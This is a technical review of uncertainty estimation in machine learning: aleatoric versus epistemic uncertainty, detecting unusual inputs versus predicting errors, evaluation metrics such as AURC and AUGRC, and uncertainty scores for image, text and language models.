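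Wizgall and colleagues tested 17 methods. The rank correlation between their estimates and the true values ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. SNGP-Het and VLGP were best at both. Both are based on Gaussian processes, which usually become less certain as inputs move away from the training data. SNGP-Het puts an approximate Gaussian process on top of a neural network with spectral normalization, and VLGP is a variational latent Gaussian process. The worst were NN-EDL, an evidential network that estimates both kinds of uncertainty in a single pass, and NN-DEUP, which takes the excess-error approach to epistemic uncertainty. The ranking was fairly stable across datasets and types of function.

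Every method's epistemic estimate matched the variance of the plausible values better than it matched the full epistemic uncertainty. The methods therefore largely did not capture errors in the model's prediction, the second term of the formula.

The framework also settles part of the argument about correlated estimates. Wizgall and colleagues calculated the correlation between the true quantities in each task and subtracted it from the correlation between the estimates. The difference, called the excess correlation, should be 0. The table gives it for five methods, first with the full definition of epistemic uncertainty and then with only the variance term. NGBoost-NIG is based on decision trees.

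| Method | Correlation between the estimates | Excess (full definition) | Excess (variance only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLGP | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| SNGP-Het | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.36 | 0.10 | −0.07 |
| MC dropout | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| NGBoost-NIG | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.58 |

By this measure, much of the correlation between the estimates is legitimate, which supports de Jong and colleagues. The true variance and the true aleatoric uncertainty were themselves correlated, at 0.42 on average. But the excess correlation was positive for nearly all methods under the full definition, so the estimates were more entangled than they should be. The deep ensemble had less excess correlation than VLGP and SNGP-Het even though its estimates were less accurate, so a low correlation between two scores doesn't show that either is accurate.

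The researchers also asked whether detecting unfamiliar inputs is a good test of epistemic estimates. They trained models on white wines and had them detect red ones. At first, ranking the methods by detection gave nearly the same order as ranking them by the accuracy of their epistemic estimates. The researchers then selected red and white wines that were equally far from the training data, and the two rankings no longer matched. Ensembles became the best detectors, with AUC-ROCs of up to 0.67, while VLGP and SNGP-Het fell to about 0.54. This weakens the case for the common practice of judging epistemic scores by their AUC-ROC on images from another dataset, since the best method depends on how the unfamiliar inputs differ from the familiar ones.

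All of these models predict numbers from tables, and nobody has applied the framework to classifiers. The ranking might not carry over, because an SNGP's two estimates had a rank correlation of at least 0.78 in the ImageNet benchmark.

*JUCAL* uses the two parts for a more modest purpose, to calibrate an ensemble's confidence. Calibration usually corrects this confidence with one constant, which makes all the predictions more certain or all of them less certain. *JUCAL* fits two constants to held-out data, one for the confidence of the individual members and one for the differences between them. It can therefore lower the ensemble's confidence more where the members disagree than elsewhere. This can improve the combined probabilities even if neither part measures only its own kind of uncertainty. It doesn't solve diagnosis, because rescaling the members' disagreement doesn't reveal what caused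 it.

### Rival definitions

A benchmark can only test a score against some definition, and researchers use several. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, trace much of the confusion to influential papers that attached several mathematical quantities to each term. Aleatoric uncertainty, for example, can refer to any of the following:

- the randomness in the process that generated the training data
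- the randomness in the data used to evaluate the model
- the uncertainty that would remain in the model's predictions after unlimited training data
- the average entropy of the predictions that the model currently considers plausible

These definitions often disagree. Suppose a model has to distinguish clear 1s from clear 4s but can use only the average brightness of each image. Some 1s and 4s are equally bright, so the model will stay uncertain about them however much data it gets. That uncertainty is aleatoric by the third definition but not by the first, because every image clearly shows one digit. If we use P(c | x), the uncertainty is epistemic, because it comes from the model.

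The right response is to give this model access to the whole image. An engineer who reads "aleatoric" as "ambiguous" would wrongly treat the digits as unreadable.

Epistemic uncertainty has the same problem. Different papers define it by the density of the training data, by the variance of predictions or by mutual information. Bickford Smith and colleagues want it to be clear when a score is only an estimate of something else. They show, for instance, that mutual information can be a very inaccurate estimate of the amount by which more data would reduce a prediction's uncertainty, though it is often presented as that amount.

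Their alternative starts from a decision and the loss from getting it wrong. It defines uncertainty as the smallest expected loss that the decision-maker can achieve given the model's predictions. This is the variance if the loss is the squared error of a numerical prediction, and the entropy if it is the logarithmic loss commonly used to train classifiers. If the loss is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for the right one, the best choice is the most probable class and the uncertainty is 1 − max p(c), where max p(c) is the maximum softmax score, a familiar supervisor.

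From this starting point, one can ask how much a particular set of new data is expected to reduce the loss. That question has a definite meaning even if "aleatoric" and "epistemic" don't. The answer can help decide which data to collect, but a supervisor can't use it to tell whether an image is foggy, adversarial or invalid, because the expected reduction could be the same for all three.

### Ignorance that more data doesn't reduce

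Many papers define epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that more training data can remove. Young proves that this definition conflicts with mutual information, the usual measure of it. The proof uses a problem with two possible inputs, 0 and 1. All the training data comes from input 0, where a fair coin toss decides each label. At input 1, a hidden bit determines whether the label is always 0 or always 1. The model has to predict that label.

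Someone who knew the hidden bit would have no uncertainty, so none of the model's 1 bit of uncertainty is aleatoric, and mutual information correctly counts all of it as epistemic. But the training labels contain no information about the hidden bit, so the uncertainty stays at 1 bit whether the model trains on ten examples of this kind or ten million. A single example from input 1 would remove it.

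Young therefore replaces the two categories with three. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even if the hidden facts are known. A second kind shrinks with more data from the same source, and a third shrinks only with data from a different source. A camera system trained only on clear days has this third kind of uncertainty about fog if clear photographs contain no information about how fog changes the view. Training it on some foggy photographs would reduce that uncertainty.

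The boundary between the second and third kinds is gradual in practice. Suppose one training example in 10,000 comes from input 1. Enough data will eventually reveal the hidden bit, but a training set of 1,000 examples has only about a 10% chance of including input 1. Extra data of the usual kind can even increase epistemic uncertainty. In one of Young's simulations, epistemic uncertainty rose by about a quarter as the number of training examples went from 2 to 32.

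The theory also shows how an ensemble can miss such uncertainty. In a noisier version of the problem, the label at input 1 matches the hidden bit 90% of the time. The true uncertainty is 0.53 bits epistemic and 0.47 bits aleatoric. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on many simulated versions of this problem. The ensembles' mutual information was 0.33 bits early in training but fell to about 0.0005 bits by the end.

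The networks had all learned the best available prediction, an even split between the two labels. The entropy formula measures epistemic uncertainty by how much the networks disagree, so it would count almost the entire bit as aleatoric. Better training therefore made the diagnosis less accurate. A supervisor would report that the input is inherently unpredictable, even though one example from the right source, if it revealed the hidden bit, would have removed more than half of the average uncertainty.

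An ordinary ensemble trains on a single dataset, so it need not learn to hedge in this way. Young analyses this case using a simple linear model with more weights than training examples. In this model, the members' disagreement depends on the scale of their random starting weights, which developers choose for other reasons, so it can be far larger or smaller than the true epistemic uncertainty. A high score may therefore reflect the training procedure as much as the input, and developers would need to recheck a fixed threshold for "lack of knowledge" whenever they change that procedure.

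### The case for keeping the distinction

Despite these objections, the two categories are still needed in practice because the right response depends on the cause of the uncertainty, as in the example of the cancer scans. De Jong and colleagues compare a clear photograph of an unfamiliar object, which a person may be able to identify, with a photograph in which something blocks the view, where the system should take another picture. Total uncertainty could be equally high for both photographs, so it can't be used to choose between the two responses.

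This argument supports trying to separate the two kinds of uncertainty, but it doesn't show that existing scores can do so. The scores that de Jong and colleagues tested tend to rise together for both photographs. The researchers conclude that such scores cannot yet be trusted without thorough testing in the setting where they will be used.

Not all critics want to abandon the distinction. Young keeps it but adds a category, to separate cases that call for more data from cases that call for different data. Mucsányi and colleagues would rather define a specific task, such as detecting corrupted images or predicting human disagreement, and choose a score that does well at it. A supervisor can still infer a cause under their approach, but the inference is based on the score's past performance with that cause rather than on a theory of what the score measures.

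Even a perfect aleatoric score would measure only how ambiguous the model's input is. A doctor who also knows the patient's history could reach a confident diagnosis from an ambiguous scan when even the best possible model, given only the scan, could not.

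## Is spotting an unusual input the same as predicting an error?

The comparison of 16 supervisors counted every corrupted or ambiguous image as a problem, even if the classifier labelled it correctly, and every nominal image as harmless, even if the classifier got it wrong. It therefore tested input detection, or flagging inputs of a certain kind. Many users care more about failure detection, or flagging wrong predictions.

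The two targets agree on invalid inputs, because any class that the classifier predicts is wrong. They can differ widely on corrupted inputs.

### An example with brightened photographs

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, brightened photographs from CIFAR-10 by different amounts. Their classifier got 93.7% of the originals right and 55.2% of the photographs with a brightness factor of 3. For 1,000 photographs of each kind, that gives:

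| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 937 | 63 |
| Brightened photographs | 552 | 448 |

A supervisor that flagged all the brightened photographs and nothing else would be a perfect input detector, with an AUC-ROC of 1. It would catch 448 of the 511 errors, but 552 of its 1,000 alarms would be for correct predictions. Its AUC-ROC for separating wrong predictions from right ones would be only 0.75.

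Another supervisor flags exactly the 511 errors. It detects failures perfectly but misses more than half of the brightened photographs, so its AUC-ROC for input detection is 0.69.

The gap can be even larger when a classifier still gets most corrupted inputs right. Mu and Gilmer's simple network correctly classified 99.2% of clean digits and 91.2% of corrupted ones, so a supervisor that flagged only the network's errors would have an AUC-ROC of 0.54 for telling corrupted digits from clean ones. A modest score on corrupted images in the 16-supervisor comparison is therefore weak evidence that a supervisor misses errors.

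### The case for testing on errors

Guérin and colleagues argue that a supervisor's real purpose is to catch errors, and that researchers adopted detecting unusual inputs as a substitute. Unusual inputs are also harder to define than errors, which can be found by comparing predictions with the labels in a test set. For example, nobody can say at what brightness a photograph becomes out-of-distribution.

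To find out how good the substitute is, they paired each of three image datasets with nine sets of unusual inputs. Three sets contained new classes, three corruptions and three adversarial attacks. With two types of classifier, this made 54 tests.

The first experiment simulated a perfect input detector, which was easy because the unusual images were already known. In at least half of the tests with new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, all of them on nominal images. For example, if a classifier gets 80 of 1,000 nominal images wrong and also receives 1,000 invalid images, which have no correct label, a perfect input detector catches 1,000 of the 1,080 errors, or 93%. The simulated detector missed a larger share of errors in the tests with corruptions and attacks, where many of its alarms were also for images the classifier got right.

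Guérin and colleagues then compared six real supervisors on catching errors and on detecting unusual inputs. Outside-the-Box, which checks whether activations stay within the range recorded in training, caught a clearly larger share of errors than the others but had no such lead in detecting unusual inputs. A researcher who chose a supervisor by how well it detects unusual inputs could therefore pick the wrong one for catching errors.

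If a supervisor is meant to catch errors rather than spot unusual inputs, it makes little sense to build it using training images that the classifier misclassifies as examples of safe inputs. Removing these images raised the average share of errors that Outside-the-Box caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of its alarms that were justified stayed at about 68%.

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) make a similar criticism of several research fields. Some researchers estimate uncertainty, some train a separate score to predict errors, and others detect unfamiliar inputs. All say they want to detect failures, but each field uses its own tests.

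Jaeger and colleagues therefore tested scores from all these fields on the same task of detecting errors, using six image datasets and several kinds of change to the inputs. The simple softmax baseline performed best overall. The main exception was images from new classes, where other scores did better.

### Measuring failure detection

For failure detection, the AUC-ROC measures how well the score separates wrong predictions from right ones. It doesn't reflect how many errors the classifier makes. Some methods change the classifier as well as the score, so a method could make the classifier worse and still get a higher AUC-ROC, for instance if the additional errors are easy to detect.

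Researchers often use measures from selective prediction, in which a system answers only when its supervisor raises no alarm. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines coverage as the share of inputs that the system accepts, and selective risk as the error rate among those inputs. Rejecting more inputs usually lowers selective risk, but it also lowers coverage.

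The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. Suppose a classifier makes five predictions and one is wrong. If the supervisor ranks the wrong prediction as the least reliable, the selective risk is 0 until the system accepts all five, when it rises to 0.20. The average over the five levels is 0.04, the best possible value for this classifier. If the supervisor ranks the wrong prediction as the third most reliable, the selective risks are 0, 0, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.20, and the average is 0.16. Subtracting the best possible value from the AURC gives the excess AURC, which is 0.12 in this case. The excess AURC makes it easier to compare supervisors of classifiers with different accuracies.

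AURC puts a lot of weight on the most trusted predictions. In the example, moving the error from last place to fourth adds 0.05, but moving it from second place to first adds 0.20. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) proposes the AUGRC instead, which averages the share of all inputs that are both accepted and wrong. Each move by one place then adds the same amount, 0.04. If *a* is the classifier's accuracy and *A* is the AUC-ROC for failure detection, then

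AUGRC = (1 − A) · a · (1 − a) + ½ (1 − a)²

A classifier with 70% accuracy and an AUC-ROC of 0.90 has an AUGRC of 0.066, while one with 95% accuracy and an AUC-ROC of 0.85 has an AUGRC of 0.008. The second system lets through far fewer errors on average, although its supervisor is worse at separating errors from correct predictions.

### Where the softmax baseline stands now

Maximum softmax is still hard to beat at predicting errors. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, compared it with 19 other scores on ImageNet classifiers. Their tests included 15 corruptions at five levels of severity, unusually difficult photographs, and drawings and other renditions. The table gives the average AUC-ROC for separating wrong predictions from right ones for three of the classifiers:

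| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Energy | 0.774 | 0.760 | 0.675 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| CANARY | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

Energy and the Mahalanobis distance detected unfamiliar inputs well in other studies, but here they do worse than maximum softmax on all three classifiers. On ViT-B/16, the Mahalanobis distance is worse than chance.

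Shin and Kim's own method, CANARY, combines maximum softmax with a measure of how unusual the features are for the predicted class. It matched or beat maximum softmax in 382 of 385 comparisons by excess AURC, but the gains in the table are less than 0.01. They found that feature distances in large part measure how clearly an input belongs to one class, which the softmax already reflects. Only the remaining variation in the features added useful information.

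Hofman and colleagues found a single ordinary network "highly competitive" with more elaborate methods at selective prediction on ImageNet, although some ensemble-based methods beat it. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt et al., 2022) found that no score consistently beat softmax at detecting errors on medical images, and that methods better at detecting unfamiliar inputs weren't necessarily better at detecting errors. However, *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* cites a benchmark of medical images from changed conditions in which no single score, including softmax, was best throughout.

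Invalid inputs remain the clearest reason to use another score alongside maximum softmax. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) mixed familiar images with images of new classes and counted a system as successful only if it accepted the correct predictions and rejected everything else. With an ImageNet classifier, adding a Mahalanobis score to maximum softmax improved the AURC from 0.098 to 0.077 when the new images were very different from the familiar ones, but only from 0.241 to 0.226 when they were similar. These figures are optimistic because they use the best pair of thresholds for the test images, which an engineer wouldn't know in advance.

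Training a classifier to detect unusual inputs can make it less accurate. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* examines outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to give low-confidence predictions on a collection of unusual images. The paper reports that this improved detection of most new classes but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes whose images looked different from the training images. It argues that many users would rather have a classifier that can label a noisy image correctly than one that flags it.

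The same distinction arises in robotics. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes that a robot's internal representations may differ from those in its training data even when it completes its task.

### What counts as an error when two labels are right?

Guérin and colleagues' definition of an error assumes that every input has one true label, so it doesn't settle what to do about ambiguity. Suppose a digit is a 3 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4. There are at least three ways to judge a prediction:

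- Compare it with the digit that the writer meant. Even a perfect classifier, which would always predict a 3, is then wrong for 40% of such digits. No supervisor can tell which 40% from the images alone.
- Accept either digit. Both predictions are then right, and an alarm is a false alarm.
- Judge the probabilities instead of the predicted class. An output of 0.6 and 0.4 is then perfect, while 0.95 and 0.05 is a mistake, even though the predicted class is the same.

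The choice of which answers count as correct can greatly change the results. Weiss and colleagues' classifiers got 53% of ambiguous digits right, but identified the intended pair of digits 95% of the time. If either digit counts as right, their error rate falls from 47% to at most 5%.

Comparing the prediction with a single outcome makes sense for a diagnosis, because the patient either has the disease or doesn't. Accepting either label is better for a photograph that shows two objects. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* found that softmax scores separated ImageNet photographs with several valid labels from photographs of new classes with an AUC-ROC of only about 0.6. AUGRC works with any of these definitions, but researchers have to choose one before they test a supervisor.

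Whether a system should raise an alarm also depends on what the user can do with the answer. If the system has to name one digit or raise an alarm, the choice depends on the penalty for each outcome. Suppose an alarm has a penalty of 1, a wrong answer has a penalty of 10, and "3" has a 0.4 probability of being wrong. Answering "3" has an expected penalty of 0.4 × 10 = 4, so an alarm is better. If the penalty for a wrong answer is only 2, the expected penalty is 0.8 and the system should answer.

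If the user can act on probabilities, as with the ambiguous cancer scan, a well-calibrated classifier should usually output them, such as 0.6 for a 3 and 0.4 for an 8 when a digit is ambiguous. Replacing those numbers with an alarm loses useful information, including that the image shows none of the other eight digits.

### Why unusual inputs still matter

A supervisor can't identify correct predictions with certainty, so raising an alarm for one may still be a sensible decision. With the same penalties of 1 for each rejection and 10 for each accepted error, accepting all 1,000 brightened photographs in the first example would give a total penalty of 4,480, while rejecting them all would give 1,000. A perfect failure detector would do better still. Accepting all the original photographs gives a total of only 630, so rejecting them all would be a mistake.

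Corruption can also disable a failure detector. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, co-written by Guérin, treats input detection and failure detection as complementary. In its aircraft-landing experiment, a network had to find the runway in each image. The input monitor checked only four image properties, including brightness and the amount of edges. The failure monitor checked whether the network's activations were in the range recorded for correct detections.

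All figures in the table are percentages of all images:

| Test images | Network wrong | Input monitor: errors caught | Input monitor: correct outputs rejected | Failure monitor: errors caught | Failure monitor: correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal test set | 20.2 | 4.1 | 15.0 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| Heavy fog | 29.3 | 28.1 | 66.6 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Heavy noise | 81.6 | 81.6 | 18.4 | 4.7 | 8.5 |

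The failure monitor raised fewer than half as many false alarms on the nominal test set. But in heavy noise, the network misclassified 81.6% of inputs, and the monitor caught only 4.7 of those 81.6 percentage points. According to the paper, such monitors depend on the network's own processing, which the noise also disturbs.

The input monitor caught every error in heavy noise only because it rejected every image. In heavy fog it rejected about 95% of images, most of which the network had processed correctly. According to the paper, this is acceptable if such conditions are rare.

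An unusual input can also mean that the system is operating outside the conditions it was designed for. The landing system's specification requires clear daylight without fog or rain. Finding the runway in one foggy image is little evidence that the network will find it in the next.

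## Does the pattern hold beyond small images?

Only half of the pattern clearly holds. In large pretrained image and text models, feature distances detect unfamiliar inputs well. Scores computed from a model's output detect natural ambiguity much less reliably than they detected generated ambiguous digits. In language models, these scores often fail to distinguish questions with several valid answers from questions the model can't answer.

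### Large image models

Many developers now use a large pretrained encoder, a network that turns images into features, without changing its weights, instead of training an image network from scratch. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, tested whether such features are enough to detect unfamiliar inputs. They score an input by the Mahalanobis distance from its features to the mean features of all familiar images, so unlike MDSA, their method doesn't need the images to be divided into classes.

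The table gives the AUC-ROC for three sizes of DINOv3, a recent image encoder:

| Familiar vs unfamiliar images | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs house numbers | 0.997 | 0.990 | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 0.864 | 0.923 | 0.970 |
| ImageNet-200 vs SSB-hard | 0.714 | 0.795 | 0.865 |
| ImageNet-200 vs NINCO | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.908 |

House numbers are easy to detect with an encoder of any size. The other three tests use new classes that resemble the familiar ones. The larger encoders did much better on these tests, probably because broad pretraining reduces feature collapse. Barkley and colleagues also tried a more elaborate detector. On ImageNet-200, its average AUC-ROC differed from that of the simple distance by 0.093 with the small encoder but by only 0.005 with the large one.

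Output-based scores can still do nearly as well as distances in feature space. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compares one score of each kind on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The distance score measures how far an image is from the nearest training images in the features of DINOv2, DINOv3's predecessor. The output-based score applies a softmax to how well CLIP matches the image to each class name. The distance score averaged 0.92 and the softmax score 0.91. The distance score was better on textures (0.93 to 0.86) but worse on photographs of places (0.88 to 0.93). Because the two scores use different encoders, the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the score.

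These experiments don't include ambiguous images. The best evidence that feature distances still fail to detect ambiguity comes from the ImageNet disentanglement benchmark, in which a Mahalanobis score was uncorrelated with human disagreement. Researchers don't seem to have repeated that test with the newest encoders.

The other half of the pattern looks weaker on natural images. Weiss and colleagues trained their classifiers on thousands of ambiguous digits, while most classifiers learn from one label per image. Singh and Pakrashi found that all eight of their networks could agree on an image whether people disagreed about it a little or a lot. Rejecting low-confidence predictions failed to remove most of the ambiguous images.

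Results on facial expressions are more encouraging. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that an aleatoric score reached an AUC-ROC of 0.897 at detecting faces on which annotators strongly disagreed. Ambiguous faces mostly had high aleatoric scores, and out-of-distribution inputs mostly had high epistemic scores. But the epistemic score also detected disagreement, with an AUC-ROC of 0.861, so a high epistemic score doesn't prove that a face is out-of-distribution.

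### Text classifiers

Feature distances also detect unfamiliar text. Barkley and colleagues tested them on CLINC150, a collection of requests to a virtual assistant, some of which match none of the known types. The Mahalanobis distance reached 0.791 with BERT, an older language model, and 0.903 with the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. But BERT did better at separating film reviews from other kinds of text, reaching 0.965 compared with 0.951 for the same Qwen3 model.

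The most detailed evidence on ambiguous text comes from *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026). A concept bottleneck model first predicts properties that people can understand, such as whether a restaurant review praises the food, and then uses them to predict the label. In this version, five small predictors share an encoder, and each estimates the probability of every concept. The range of their estimates for a concept forms a "credal" interval, such as 0.6 to 0.8.

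The variance among the five estimates is the epistemic score. The aleatoric score comes from a separate output that learns to predict how much human annotators disagree. The table shows rank correlations for the version that uses an encoder called RoBERTa:

| Dataset | Epistemic score with errors | Aleatoric score with annotator disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| CEBaB (restaurant reviews) | 0.287 | 0.785 |
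| HateXplain (toxic posts) | 0.267 | 0.445 |
| GoEmotions (emotions) | 0.071 | 0.198 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.342 | no disagreement labels |

The epistemic score tracks errors on all four datasets, though only weakly on GoEmotions. The aleatoric score depends heavily on training with disagreement labels. Removing the separate output on CEBaB lowered its correlation from 0.785 to 0.356, the same as for an ordinary ensemble of concept models. An alternative that learned without annotator labels reached 0.523. The epistemic correlation hardly changed in any of these tests.

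On SST-2, the aleatoric score had a correlation of −0.112 with errors. Mukherjee and colleagues cite this to support their claim that the two scores measure different things. The correlation can't show whether the aleatoric score tracks ambiguity, because SST-2 has no data on human disagreement to compare the score with.

The correlation of 0.785 on CEBaB probably overstates how well the method would detect ambiguity in general, and the correlation on GoEmotions was only 0.198. CEBaB's annotators could answer "unknown" for a concept, and they did so for about half of the labels, including 75% of those for noise level, presumably because many reviews never mention noise. Recognising that a topic is missing is easier than recognising that a sentence has two plausible meanings.

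The classifier was 85.7% accurate on reviews with a high aleatoric score (ambiguous) but a low epistemic score, compared with 78.8% when both scores were low and 56.6% when only the epistemic score was high. A supervisor that rejected reviews for ambiguity alone would therefore discard some of the most accurate predictions.

One other result can't be right as stated. Mukherjee and colleagues report that replacing the concepts that had the highest aleatoric scores with their true values raised accuracy on SST-2 by 19.1 percentage points. But all their classifiers started with an accuracy of at least 88.6% on that dataset, so the gain could be at most 11.4 points.

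### Language models

A language model writes an answer instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. Researchers can still compute something like softmax entropy by asking the same question several times and grouping the answers by meaning. The entropy of the groups' shares is called semantic entropy. If eight of ten answers mean "Paris" and two mean "Lyon", the semantic entropy is 0.72 bits.

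Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, tested this and other scores on questions with several valid answers. They estimated the true probability of each answer from how often Wikipedia states the corresponding fact. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", this gave 0.35 for heat, 0.36 for fuel and 0.29 for oxygen. They then measured epistemic uncertainty by how far the model's probabilities p(a) are from these estimates p*(a):

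Σ p*(a) log₂ [p*(a) / p(a)]

Suppose a model gives each of three answers a probability of one third. The entropy of this output is 1.58 bits. For the fire question, the output is almost perfect, and its epistemic uncertainty is only 0.006 bits. If only one of the three answers is right, the same output has an epistemic uncertainty of 1.58 bits. Tomov and colleagues prove that no score computed only from the output probabilities can reliably distinguish these cases.

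They measured how often a score ranked two questions in the right order of epistemic uncertainty, with 0.5 again being chance. The ranges cover six language models:

| Score | One right answer | Several, 468 questions | Several, 2,553 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Mutual information between three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
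| Small network trained on internal activations | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

These scores do mix ambiguity with ignorance, but how much depends on how epistemic uncertainty is defined. By this measure, a model that always answers "heat" has high epistemic uncertainty because it gives fuel and oxygen almost no probability, even though it is always right and many users wouldn't call it ignorant.

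Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, avoid this problem by accepting any valid answer. They prepared 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single answer, one with several valid answers and one too vague to answer without clarification. They scored 16 methods on a scale where 1 means rejecting uncertain answers removes errors as efficiently as possible and 0 means it is no better than rejecting answers at random.

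Semantic entropy averaged 0.589 on the single-answer questions, 0.429 on those with several answers, and 0.444 on a mixture of single-answer and vague questions. Prompting the model for its confidence worked slightly better on single-answer questions (0.611) but dropped to 0.262 on those with several answers. All 16 methods got worse but remained better than random.

The two kinds of ambiguity had opposite effects on uncertainty scores. If a question has four valid answers and a model gives each a probability of 0.25, a score based on the chosen answer's probability will indicate high uncertainty, even though the model would be right whichever it chose. When a question was vague, the models usually picked one interpretation and answered confidently. Their uncertainty was lower than on questions they got wrong, so a supervisor would often miss cases where the system should ask the user what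 they meant. The tests used non-reasoning models from 2024 and 2025, so newer systems may behave differently.

A language model can also be confidently wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (2026) argues that most current methods for estimating uncertainty measure how consistent a model's answers are, not whether they are correct, so they miss errors the model repeats every time.

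Some methods look for ambiguity in the question instead of the answers. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, ask a model to list possible clarifications of a question, group those with the same meaning and compute the entropy of the groups. For example, "When did the series The Office end?" could refer to the British or the American series. A model that knows only the American one might give the same date for both, so any method that compares answers would miss the ambiguity.

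Across three benchmarks, this approach detected ambiguous inputs with an average AUC-ROC of 0.633, compared with 0.609 for the best method that compares answers. Both figures are far below the 0.97 that softmax entropy reached on generated digits. Nahum and colleagues kept the clarifications fixed and changed only the model that answered them. On one benchmark, using a smaller model lowered the AUC-ROC by up to 0.042, which suggests that gaps in what the model has learned affect a score meant to measure ambiguity.

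There is some evidence that answers contain information that a single score loses. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) describes a method that examines ten answers and attributes the uncertainty to an ambiguous question, a knowledge gap or both. Clarifying the question reduced uncertainty most when the method had identified ambiguity as the cause and least when it had identified a knowledge gap. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that knowing whether a question is ambiguous helps predict errors from uncertainty, though its models must be trained on questions labeled for ambiguity.

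### Does the distinction suit a conversation?

Kirchhof and colleagues argue that dividing uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts suits conversational agents poorly. Suppose a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out but doesn't name a country. The question alone doesn't determine the answer, so the uncertainty seems aleatoric. But the agent can reduce the uncertainty by asking which country the user means, which makes it seem epistemic. Once the agent stops asking questions, any remaining uncertainty seems aleatoric again.

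Kirchhof and colleagues find two interpretations equally reasonable. A follow-up question could produce a new, longer input and leave the original as ambiguous as before, which would preserve the distinction, or the uncertainty could have been reducible from the start. They would rather study how agents can recognise incomplete requests, choose follow-up questions and explain their uncertainty in words.

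They also accept that the two terms remain useful, for instance when choosing training data, and that numbers are better than words for output that another program reads. Their objection is therefore weaker for a supervisor that scores one fixed image and can't ask for another.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, would keep the distinction but make it depend on what the system can do. They define epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that an available experiment can reduce, and asking the user a question counts as an experiment. If Y is the answer, x the question and c a possible clarification, the uncertainty that clarification can remove is

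H(Y | x) − average over c of H(Y | x, c)

Suppose a model assigns equal probability to two release dates, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Clarification removes the whole bit if specifying the country would make one date certain. If the two dates would still be equally likely, the model should look up the answer instead, because clarification would not reduce the uncertainty.

Other researchers use the same formula to measure aleatoric, or irreducible, uncertainty. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object that it makes no sense to call uncertainty irreducible and then propose to reduce it by asking the user. Their new name for the quantity removes that contradiction but doesn't make the estimate more accurate. One of the answer-based methods that Nahum and colleagues tested estimates the same quantity, and gaps in the answering model's knowledge affected its estimates.

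### Systems that output a number

A network that steers a car outputs an angle, so it has no class probabilities for computing a softmax score. Most unfamiliarity scores are easy to adapt to such a network. An autoencoder doesn't use the classifier, and Barkley and colleagues showed that the Mahalanobis distance works with a single mean for all the training data. LSA can compare an input with all the training traces instead of those in one class. DSA is harder to adapt because its denominator is the distance to another class.

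A common substitute for softmax probabilities is to train the network to predict a variance along with the angle. For an ensemble, the total uncertainty then splits as follows:

total variance = average predicted variance + variance of the predicted angles

The first part is the aleatoric score and the second is the epistemic score. If two networks predict 10° and 14°, each with a variance of 9, the aleatoric part is 9, the epistemic part is 4 and the total is 13.

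Variance describes some kinds of ambiguity badly. Suppose half of all drivers at a fork steer 20° to the left and half steer 20° to the right. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is 0°, straight at the barrier. A large variance could trigger an alarm, but it wouldn't show that there are two good answers and that the average is not one of them. A network that outputs probabilities for several ranges of angles could represent both answers, and a supervisor could then use softmax scores again.

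The predicted variance may also fail on unfamiliar inputs. Kirchhof and colleagues cite Valdenegro-Toro and Mori (2022), who found aleatoric estimates unreliable on such inputs, particularly for networks that predict numbers. Those networks sometimes gave the same variance regardless of the input. A low predicted variance on an unfamiliar road would then be no better evidence of a correct prediction than a high softmax probability for a picture of a shoe.

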